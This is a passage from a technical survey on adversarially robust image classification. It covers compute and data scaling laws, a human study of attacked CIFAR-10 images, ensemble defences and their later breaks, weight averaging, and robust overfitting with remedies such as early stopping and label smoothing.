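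The benefit also shrinks as networks grow. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-106-16, which has about 50% more parameters than WRN-70-16, on a million generated images and gained only 0.4 points. In 2021, Huang and colleagues (*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*) and Wu and colleagues (*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*) found that more width or depth does not always help. Wu and colleagues' WRN-34-15 reached 60.65% on RobustBench with extra data, below the 62.76% of the smaller WRN-28-10 from 2020. The two networks were trained with different settings, which evidently mattered more than size.

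### Whether data or capacity runs out first

Prach and Lampert tested which of the two limits guaranteed robustness. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than the input does. If the correct class leads by a large enough margin, no perturbation up to a given Euclidean length can change the answer. They measured the share of test images with this guarantee for perturbations of length up to 36/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

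One experiment used subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs for smaller subsets so that the computation stayed the same. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified robust accuracy. Training for longer on the same data helped much less, and the gain levelled off.

The networks could fit the training images robustly, so a lack of capacity could not explain their poor results on test images. One of them had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training set even for perturbations seven times as large as the test budget. Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the bottleneck with the amount of training data now in use. When they added as many as a million generated images without enlarging the networks, the gains eventually diminished.

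They also investigated why robust classification needs so much data. They split the CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 principal components, ordered by how much the images vary along each. The components after the first 512 contain only 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on these alone still classified 85% of test images correctly. A robust network cannot use such faint differences because a small perturbation can erase them. The first 16 components contain 72% of the variation, but certified robust accuracy with those alone was 31%, compared with 62% for the full images.

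These results agree with the earlier evidence for the ℓ∞ limit, where a wide network also fitted all 50,000 attacked training images. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, adding data therefore helps more than enlarging the network. Once a developer has millions of generated images, a small network limits further improvement, and the developer has to increase network size and data together.

### Robust accuracy as a power of compute

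Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 GPU-hours, to measure the effect of additional computation. They trained networks of four sizes, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, with either the min-max objective or TRADES. They also varied the activation function, the number of attack steps (from 1 to 10) and the length of training, and added a million generated images to some runs.

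They first trained a statistical model to predict robust accuracy from these choices. Generated images, the training loss and the parameter count were the most useful predictors. The loss and weight averaging made a large difference without generated images, but they mattered less, and network size mattered more, when generated images were used.

They then divided the runs into 19 ranges of training compute, took the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted a power law:

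$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

FLOPs are floating-point operations, the individual calculations in a training run. The constant C depends on the unit used to count them, so only the exponent matters for comparing budgets. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which turns 60% into about 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the compute, but that figure is very uncertain because the exponent has only one significant digit. An exponent of 0.015, the boundary between rounding to 0.01 and 0.02, would give a factor of about 30,000.

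Electricity use and carbon emissions grow almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95 for emissions, so those extra 1.4 points would mean about nine times the emissions. The price and emissions of a single run are moderate. Training a WRN-70-16 for 400 epochs takes more than 16 days on four V100 processors. If each draws 250 watts, the run uses about 600 kilowatt-hours, including the paper's allowance for cooling. Using the paper's figures for electricity prices and the American power supply, that costs about $73 and emits roughly 340 kg of carbon dioxide.

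The power law describes the recipes in the study and is not a limit on adversarial training in general. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%, and others have since exceeded 73% with more and better generated images. Debenedetti and colleagues also failed to reproduce a result by Gowal and colleagues. Using the published settings for a WRN-70-16 and a million generated images, they got 59.92% instead of 63.58%. Under their power law, closing this gap would take nearly 400 times the compute. Unidentified implementation details can evidently matter more than a very large increase in compute.

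### A scaling law that includes image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 training runs and modelled network size, data and image quality separately. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings with FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. The networks saw almost every image only once, so the results reflect the value of new images, not repetition.

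Their main formula predicts the TRADES loss on attacked test images from the number of parameters, N, the number of training images, D, and the FID:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\eta}$$

The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28, E = 0.48 and η = 0.16. The first term is the loss from the network's limited size, and the second is the loss from the limited number of images. Doubling N or D reduces the corresponding term by about 15%. The third term is a floor, which increasing N or D cannot lower. Poorer images raise this floor and, because ζ is negative, reduce the benefit of adding more images. The formula correctly predicted the loss for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

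Their record network, WRN-94-16, has 366 million parameters and saw 500 million generated images in training, 300 million of them distinct. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, so about four fifths of the predicted loss is the floor. A straight line fitted to their results converts loss into accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For this network, the line predicts about 74% accuracy, close to the 73.71% measured with AutoAttack. The match is partly luck, because the line predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack, and because the training also included real CIFAR-10 images.

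**Dividing compute between network size and images.** An adversarial training step with TRADES and a ten-step attack takes about as much compute as 27 forward passes through the network, with 21 for the attack and six for computing the loss and updating the parameters. The total compute of a run is about 7,822 × N × D. With good images, the formula implies that N and D should grow at about the same rate as compute increases, so a run with a hundred times the compute should use a network about ten times as large and ten times as many images. With the poorest images, a simpler fit implied that far more of any increase should go to the network, because additional images helped less.

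By this standard, the WRN-70-16 of Wang and colleagues was too large for its budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Halving a network from its optimal size adds only about 10% to the compute needed to reach the same loss, and the smaller network then takes less compute to run.

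With the best division of the compute budget and an FID of 1.65, the fitted values imply robust accuracy of about 73% at 10²¹ FLOPs, 76% at 10²² and 78% at 10²³. The power law of Debenedetti and colleagues would give a similar increase for the first step, from 73% to 75%. The two predictions differ more in the long run, because a power law rises without limit, while this formula levels off at about 84% with the best generator in the study and about 90% with perfect generated images.

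Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that approaching the 90% limit, which is also their estimate of human performance, would require about 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect data. This is about 700 million times the compute of their record run and would take 25,000 modern GPUs about 3,000 years. They conclude that progress will have to come from better algorithms and architectures.

Their alternative formula, which models overfitting to poor images, has a slightly higher floor and implies a limit of about 87%, so the 90% is approximate. All the formulas describe WideResNets. The vision transformer that Wu, Song and colleagues trained in 2025 reached about 75% with 302 million parameters and 500 million images seen in training. That is slightly better than the formula predicts for a WideResNet with the same numbers of parameters and images, so other architectures may scale differently.

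### Attacked images that people misclassify

To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their record network. GPT-4 and three members of the research team classified the attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then did the same for the clean versions.

The people correctly classified about 64% of the difficult attacked images on average, and each person did at least 21% worse on them than on the clean versions. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network had got right, which gives an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole attacked test set. This is close to the limit from the scaling formula. GPT-4 scored 44% on the difficult images, or 85.31% overall under the same assumption.

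An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had made one kind of object look like another. The rest no longer showed any clear object. Without the invalid images, the record network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate to 96.46%.

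The human figure is an estimate from a very small study whose three participants knew the dataset and the purpose of the research. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The attacks targeted the network, so the figure does not measure people's robustness to attacks designed to fool them, which might succeed more often. The number of invalid images may also depend on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made by attacking robust networks fooled people more easily.

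Even so, the study is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what a small picture shows. The benchmark then counts a reasonable answer as an error. The same problem can affect training. In one example, the ten-step attack used for training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the image was still labelled "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from training as well as from the benchmark.

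## Combining several networks

A developer can use extra computation to train several networks instead of one larger one. Some methods use the additional networks only during training, to generate attacks. Others run several networks on every image and combine their predictions. A variant that needs much less computation averages the weights that a single network has at different points in training.

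### Other networks as a source of attacks

Early attempts at adversarial training on ImageNet saved time by using a single-step attack, which computes one gradient and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction the gradient indicates. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network can reach a low loss on such attacks without becoming robust. Its loss can become so sharply curved around each training image that a single gradient no longer points towards a harmful perturbation, so the training loss is low only because the attack is weak.

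An Inception v3 network was adversarially trained on single-step attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/256, about twice the usual one. It classified 73.4% of images correctly under a single-step attack that used its own gradients, but only 63.7% when the perturbations came from a different, undefended network. An attack that does not use the network's weights should not do more damage than one that does, so the network's gradients must have been misleading. Adding a small random step before the gradient step reduced accuracy to 35.2%.

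Their remedy relies on transfer: a perturbation computed against one network often fools another. Ensemble adversarial training has four steps:

1. Train one or more ordinary networks and freeze them.
2. For each batch, pick at random either the network in training or one of the frozen ones.
3. Compute single-step perturbations against that network for half of the images.
4. Update the network in training on the whole batch, clean and perturbed images together.

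Attacks generated on frozen networks do not depend on the weights of the network being trained, so training that network cannot weaken them. The table shows each network's accuracy on ImageNet test images. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across a set of attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

| Network and training | No attack | Direct single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
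|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, single-step | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3, two frozen networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, three frozen networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two frozen networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

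With Inception v3, adding a third frozen network raised accuracy against transferred attacks by only 0.6 points and lowered it against the direct attack by 13 points. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained, and little from the variety of attacks.

The method gives no real protection against an attacker who knows the weights. Under direct attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, the networks failed about as often as networks given single-step training. PGD training avoids the original problem by making the attack stronger.

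The method did well against attackers without access to the weights. The Inception ResNet v2 network came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on deliberately easy images. Tramèr and colleagues then released it, and most of the leading entries in the final round built on it. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3%, but one attack reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, was the released network with random changes made to the image beforehand.

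### Why the members of an ensemble share weaknesses

An ensemble usually runs several networks, its members, on the same image and averages their class probabilities. This reliably reduces errors in ordinary classification because the members make partly different mistakes. Averaging helps less against adversarial examples. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, point out that networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn similar features, so a perturbation that fools one is likely to fool the rest. When they averaged three ordinary ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the ensemble had a standard accuracy of 93.2%, but only 6.6% under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.02, about 5/255.

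An attacker who knows all the weights can use PGD on the whole ensemble at once, because the average of several networks is also a network with a gradient. Making the networks differ helps only if few perturbations within the budget fool enough of them at the same time to make the average wrong.

### Methods that make the members differ

Pang and colleagues' method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), leaves the members free to agree on the correct class and pushes them to disagree about the wrong ones. It trains K members together on the loss

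$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(F^k, y) \;-\; \alpha\,H(\bar F) \;-\; \beta \log\det\big(M^\top M\big)$$

Here F^k is the set of class probabilities from member k, F̄ is their average, and H is the entropy, which is high when probability is spread evenly. Column k of the matrix M holds the probabilities that member k gives to the wrong classes, rescaled to length one. The determinant is 1 if these columns are at right angles to one another and 0 if two are the same.

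Suppose three members each give a picture of a dog a 70% probability of being a dog. The determinant reaches 1 if one member divides its remaining 30% among automobile, frog and ship, another among airplane, truck and cat, and the last among bird, deer and horse. The members then share no likely wrong answer that an attacker could target. The entropy term is needed because without it the best solution gives the correct class a probability of 100%, which leaves nothing to divide among the wrong classes.

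ADP made each member slightly less accurate, but the ensemble's standard accuracy rose from 93.2% to 93.4%. Its accuracy under the ten-step attack rose from 23.4% to 48.4% at a budget of 0.01 and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, compare the members' gradients instead of their predictions. If the loss of two members rises in the same direction, one perturbation can fool both. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) measures this with the cosine similarity between the gradients g of every pair of members:

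$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big)$$

Training adds a multiple of this term to the average classification loss. The networks also need an activation function whose slope is never zero, because the usual one sets many gradient entries to zero, and the term then has little effect on training.

Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed protection only against transferred attacks. On CIFAR-10 they used ensembles of five small convolutional networks and a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. Under the worst transferred attack, an ordinary ensemble had 8.8% accuracy and one trained with GAL had 35.0%. Ensemble adversarial training, which uses attacks from other networks, was more effective even in the setting GAL was designed for. It reached 59.9% alone and 66.9% combined with GAL. The combination lowered standard accuracy from 85.1% to 80.5%.

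DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples generated by the other members, according to *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021), so that each learns to resist examples that fool the others. TRS, a 2021 method, penalises similar gradients, as GAL does, and also sharp changes in each member's loss. The second penalty matters because gradients that differ at the original image may still align a short distance away, well within the attacker's perturbation budget.

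### What stronger tests found

Later tests showed that ADP was not robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that the networks Pang and colleagues had released had 0% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, compared with the published 48.4%. Most of the original attacks had stopped before they converged, and several were so alike that they failed on the same images. The paper also reports that two other ensemble defences were not robust either. One, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among networks that store their numbers at different precisions, and its accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031.

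A more recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", seemed to have better evidence. It builds an ensemble inside a single network, without adversarial training. The network receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, and separate classifiers make predictions from its intermediate layers. A rule called CrossMax combines their scores so that one layer's very high scores cannot determine the answer alone. Attacks on the network also produced perturbations that looked like the target class, a property researchers associate with robust networks.

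In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and tested it at 8/255. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Attacks adapted to the defence reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. The defence's random noise and CrossMax rule had made the gradients misleading, so AutoAttack missed most of the adversarial examples.

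The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong because a programming error allowed perturbations larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's two developers, found the error, and the figures of 11% and 14% come from the corrected attack. They are based on 100 test images per dataset, with a standard deviation of one to three percentage points over ten runs, which is precise enough to detect a drop of this size. They do not cover the larger, adversarially trained versions of the defence, which its developers had not released.

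In the cases tested this way, members with little robustness of their own have never produced a robust ensemble. These failures don't prove that differences between members are useless.

### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

A mixed classifier has two members with different jobs. One comes from ordinary training and is accurate on clean images. The other comes from adversarial training and holds up under attack. The class probabilities of the mixture are

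$$(1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x), \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1$$

where g is the accurate network and h the robust one. Suppose an attack makes the accurate network completely certain of a wrong class. That class gains 1 − α, so the correct class still wins if the robust network prefers it by a margin of more than (1 − α)/α. With α = 0.8, the margin has to exceed 0.25. If α were below ½, the required margin would be more than 1, which no network can reach, and the fooled network would always win.

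The mixture also has to let the accurate network correct the robust one's mistakes on clean images. This is possible because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even when the right answers are on attacked images and the wrong ones are on clean images. Suppose α = 0.8 and, for a clean picture of a dog, the robust network gives "cat" 40% and "dog" 35%, while the accurate network gives "dog" 100%. The mixture then gives "dog" 48% and "cat" 32%. If an attack on a picture of a cat makes the accurate network give "dog" 100%, but the robust one gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 30%, the mixture still favours "cat", by 48% to 44%.

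*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) widens this difference in confidence without retraining either network. It sets the accurate network's probability for its top class to 100%, which removes the extra confidence that network shows when an attack has fooled it. It then passes the robust network's raw scores through a formula that shrinks small leads and enlarges big ones. A search chooses the formula's three adjustable numbers and α to minimise the number of wrong answers on clean images that exceed the margin, while keeping a set share of the correct answers under attack above it.

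The table gives RobustBench's figures for CIFAR-10. Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method from the same line of research, needs a third, trained network to set the mixing weight.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RaWRN-70-16, the robust member of MixedNUTS, alone | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |

MixedNUTS makes over a quarter fewer errors on clean images than its robust member, but its robust accuracy is 1.4 points lower. The trade-off is better on CIFAR-100, where standard accuracy rises by 7.86 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.87. The robustness still comes from the robust member, which was trained on 50 million generated images. Mixing can recover standard accuracy after adversarial training, and a developer can later adjust the balance between the two accuracies without retraining, whereas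 changing β in TRADES requires a new training run.

Setting a probability to exactly 100% removes the gradient, which could have made MixedNUTS look stronger than it is. Bai and colleagues therefore let their attacks use the gradient of a smooth stand-in for the mixture. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 69.71% under this adapted version of AutoAttack and 70.08% under the ordinary one. The small difference suggests that hidden gradients explain little of the result.

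### Averaging the weights of one run

A network's weights keep changing throughout training, and each version of them makes slightly different predictions. Weight averaging combines these versions into one network. The usual form is an exponential moving average, which the developer updates after every training step:

$$\bar\theta_t = \tau\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\tau)\,\theta_t$$

Training updates the weights θ as usual, and testing uses the averaged weights θ̄. With τ = 0.999, the last 1,000 steps make up 63% of the average. Hongjun Wang and Yisen Wang named the approach self-ensemble adversarial training in 2022.

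Averaging the weights of several versions of a network approximates an ensemble as long as the versions are close together. Small changes in the weights then change the predictions almost in proportion, so averaging the weights gives nearly the same result as averaging the predictions. This does not hold for networks from separate training runs, because the same position in two networks may serve different purposes. Bai and colleagues note that methods that mix weights generally require the same architecture and starting point.

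RobustBench lists Huang and colleagues' WRN-34-R with and without the moving average. Averaging raised its robust accuracy from 61.56% to 62.54% and its standard accuracy from 90.56% to 91.23%. Gains in both at once are unusual, but one comparison is not enough to establish their size. Averaging made less difference in Debenedetti and colleagues' runs with generated images. Gowda and colleagues' method, CURE, also keeps an averaged second model.

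### Training and inference costs

| Approach | Extra cost of training | Networks run per test image |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen networks supply attacks | training the frozen networks, and more epochs | 1 |
| Ensemble of K members | K networks instead of one | K |
| Accurate and robust network mixed | an ordinary network and a short search | 2 |
| Moving average of weights | a second copy of the weights | 1 |

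Ensemble adversarial training can take little compute per batch, because a developer can compute the frozen networks' gradients once for the whole training set. However, the attacks are harder to learn from. Training Inception v3 this way took 280 epochs, compared with 187 for single-step training, partly because the batches were smaller.

The diversity terms add little training time. ADP lengthened an epoch from 204 to 227 seconds with five members, and from 692 to 744 seconds with 20. Nearly all of the added computation comes from running more members, which the ensemble must also do for every image it classifies. PGD training of a whole ensemble would also have to run every attack step through every member.

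For MixedNUTS, the search takes under ten seconds on a laptop once the developer has attacked a set of images. Attacking 1,000 CIFAR-100 images took about an hour on one graphics processor, which is negligible compared with the time needed to train the robust member. The lasting overhead is running a second large network on every image.

A developer with enough compute to run K networks on each image could instead run one network K times as large, and published results favour the single network. As of April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list had no entry for ADP, GAL, DVERGE or TRS. Its only conventional ensemble, three ResNet-50 networks from 2020, had a robust accuracy of 51.56%, seven points below a single PreActResNet-18 trained on 100 million generated images. The two used very different amounts of data, so the gap does not measure the value of ensembling, and the list has no comparison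 at equal data and compute.

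## Watching the training run for overfitting

The final weights of an adversarial training run are often not the most robust ones it produced, whether a developer trains one network or several. Robust accuracy on new images can peak partway through and then fall, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) called this robust overfitting, and the researchers found it on every dataset they tried.

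When a model overfits, its robust accuracy drops while training loss keeps falling and standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises slightly, so the figures developers usually watch don't reveal the problem. To detect it, a developer has to hold back some labelled images and attack them after every epoch. With 1,000 held-out images and the same attack as in training, this adds only about 2% to the computation.

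Single-step training can also cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists only the weak attack it trained on. A stronger attack on the training images reveals this failure, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images.

### The fall after the learning rate drops

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. A common schedule for 200 epochs starts the rate at 0.1 and divides it by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Rice and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 this way, using the min-max objective. Robust accuracy rose to 56.8% just after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

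The table gives their results under PGD. The best figure is the highest at any epoch, and the final figure is the average over the last five. The last column shows the fall from best to final when they limited perturbations by Euclidean length instead.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall in points | Fall, Euclidean limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 1.2 |
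| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 31.8 |

For ImageNet, they continued training networks that other researchers had published. The final ℓ∞ accuracy varied by about nine points from epoch to epoch, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

The sudden drop in the learning rate is not the underlying cause of the overfitting. With schedules that lower the rate gradually, the curves were smoother but still fell, and their peaks were lower. On SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01, the decline began before the first reduction in the rate.

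### Early stopping and the other remedies

Early stopping means keeping the weights from the epoch with the best held-out accuracy. Rice and colleagues tested it against other standard remedies on CIFAR-10 with a small network, PreActResNet-18, choosing the best setting for each remedy:

| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
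| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

The final figure for early stopping is the test accuracy of the weights chosen using held-out images. The paper gives two final figures for the ℓ2 penalty, both well below the figure for early stopping. Strong penalties removed the overfitting, but the network then fitted even the training images poorly. Only extra images clearly improved on early stopping, and only when combined with it.

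Early stopping also changed how newer methods compared with the original min-max objective. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than the min-max objective seemed able to reach. But its released code stops training one epoch after the learning rate drops, when robust accuracy is near its peak. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. With early stopping, the min-max objective reached 57.7% under the attack from the TRADES paper. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains from new algorithms.

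That conclusion was probably too strong for TRADES. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES and another with the min-max objective, ending each run ten epochs after the first learning-rate drop. They tested both networks with adaptive auto attack, which is stronger than plain PGD. The TRADES network had 54.08% robust accuracy and the min-max network 51.80%, although the min-max network had higher standard accuracy. Much of TRADES's lead in the original comparison came from the stopping point, but some of it seems to be real.

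### Memorising one-hot labels

Early stopping avoids the decline but doesn't reveal its cause. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) attribute it to one-hot labels, which give 100% probability to one class. Adversarial training pushes the network towards that answer for every perturbation of the image. Some images lie so close to a decision boundary that no sensible classifier would be certain about all their perturbed versions. The network can fit the labels for those images only by memorising them, which distorts the boundary for others.

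A network can memorise the training set even under adversarial training. After every CIFAR-10 image was given a random label, a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, which it could only do by memorising each one. Training with the min-max objective failed to converge.

The difference comes from the gradients. TRADES has a separate loss for clean images, so the network memorises those first and their perturbed versions later. The min-max objective uses attacked images from the start, and the attack changes whenever the weights do, so successive gradients point in inconsistent directions. When the researchers began with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the attacked one, the network could fit random labels under the min-max objective too, so it had enough capacity in both cases.

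Two observations link memorisation to the fall in test accuracy, though neither proves that memorising difficult images causes it. Robust overfitting disappeared when the perturbation budget was small, as expected if one-hot labels suit slightly altered images but not heavily altered ones. The training images with the highest loss under attack were also largely the same for two networks trained from different random starting points (rank correlation 0.85), so difficulty depends mostly on the images themselves.

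A more direct test is to discourage certainty and see whether the decline goes away. The researchers used temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image:

$$p_i \leftarrow \eta\, p_i + (1-\eta)\, f_\theta(x_i)$$

The training loss then gains a penalty, $w\,\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta)-\hat p_i\|^2$, where $\hat p_i$ is the average rescaled to sum to 1. If the network's predictions for an image have shifted between "cat" and "dog" for 100 epochs, the penalty raises the loss when the network later gives "cat" a probability near 1. With η = 0.9, the average reflects roughly the last ten epochs.

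On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from a peak of 52.6% to a final 44.9% without temporal ensembling, and from 55.8% to 54.8% with it. Under AutoAttack, temporal ensembling raised final accuracy from 41.8% to 49.6%. The PGD peak also rose, so softer targets improve robust accuracy beyond what early stopping would have preserved.

### Labels that no longer fit the attacked image

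Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, attribute overfitting to label noise that the attack introduces. Developers give each perturbed image the label of the original, but the perturbation may have changed what the picture shows. Suppose an attack turns clear pictures of cats into pictures that deserve the label "cat" with 90% probability. Labelling all of them "cat" is then equivalent to mislabelling about a tenth of them. The training set will therefore contain label noise even if the original dataset has no errors.

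They prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. Apart from a term for sampling error, it is

$$\text{label noise} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here q is the average true probability of the assigned labels, L limits how fast that probability changes with the image, and σ_m and σ_M are the least and greatest curvature of the probability near the image. For small budgets the first term dominates, so the guaranteed noise grows with ε and with the share of ambiguous images. For large budgets the second term can make the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

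Their main experiment tests the perturbed images separately from the rest of adversarial training. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, perturbed each one once using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on these fixed images with standard training. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, test error fell and then clearly rose. It did not rise when they trained on the original images, or on images with Gaussian noise as large as 80/255.

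So overfitting does not require an attack that keeps changing during training, and large perturbations alone do not cause it. However, the budget was twice the usual 8/255, so the result may not carry over fully to that setting. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found in their human study give the result some support at 8/255.

Wrong labels in the original dataset have a similar effect. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, adversarial error rose sharply as the researchers added random labels, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. Stopping training early reduced the damage. A developer who uses pseudo-labels may face errors in both the original labels and the pseudo-labels.

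Dong, Liu and Shang also found that the decline in robustness can reverse. They trained a WRN-28-5 on CIFAR-10 at a fixed learning rate, and after about 1,000 epochs its robust test error began to fall again. Ordinary training on noisy labels shows the same pattern, which researchers call double descent. A medium-sized network kept getting worse after its robustness peaked, and a small one improved throughout. Waiting for the second improvement would take at least five times as long as a normal run.

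### Hard examples

To find which images cause the harm, Lee and colleagues count how often the network misclassifies each training image during the early epochs. They call the images with the most errors "hard".

They begin with a theorem about a linear classifier that passes its score through the logistic function σ. Suppose two images are on the correct side of the boundary, a hard one at distance d₁ and an easy one at a greater distance d₂. Each image's pull on the weights is roughly proportional to σ(−d), and an attack shortens both distances by ε. The theorem states that

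$$\sigma(-d_1)-\sigma(-d_2) \;<\; \sigma(-(d_1-\varepsilon))-\sigma(-(d_2-\varepsilon)) \qquad \text{if } 0<\varepsilon<\tfrac{d_1+d_2}{2}$$

If the hard image has a distance of 1 and the easy image a distance of 4, an attack with ε = 1 raises the hard image's pull from 0.27 to 0.50 and the easy image's only from 0.02 to 0.05. The gap grows from 0.25 to 0.45. The theorem assumes inputs of nearly equal length and does not cover neural networks, but measurements on a WRN-28-10 agreed with it. Larger budgets sharply increased the average error on the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images and barely changed it on the 10,000 easiest.

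The accuracy curves show that the network began to fit the hard training images after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. Robust accuracy on those images began to climb, and robust accuracy on test images began to fall at the same time. Accuracy on the easy training images did not change. In ordinary training, test accuracy declined only marginally after the learning rate dropped.

Since two things can happen together without one causing the other, Lee and colleagues also removed images from the training set:

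| Training images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Discarding the hard images, a fifth of the data, raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points, which is surprising for a method that is short of data. It also lowered standard accuracy by 2.5 points. Removing more than about 20% of the images began to lower robust accuracy again, and the benefit of removal shrank with smaller budgets.

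Other experiments suggest that the network learns almost nothing general about robustness from the hardest images. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 77.60% standard accuracy, close to the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave 8.68% robust accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing, while the easiest gave 39.56%. When the researchers randomly relabelled the 5,000 hardest images in the full training set, robust accuracy at the end of a long run fell only from 46.1% to 45.7%.

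The hard images include far more animals than vehicles, so removing them also changes the mix of classes. In a test with TRADES, removing the hardest tenth of the whole training set raised robust accuracy by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.14 points when the hardest tenth of each class was removed. Some of the benefit of pruning may therefore come from the changed mix.

### Label smoothing in proportion to difficulty

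Instead of discarding hard images, Lee and colleagues soften their labels. Label smoothing gives the correct class a probability below 100% and divides the rest among the other classes. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), sets the correct class's probability for image i to

$$\lambda_i = 1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

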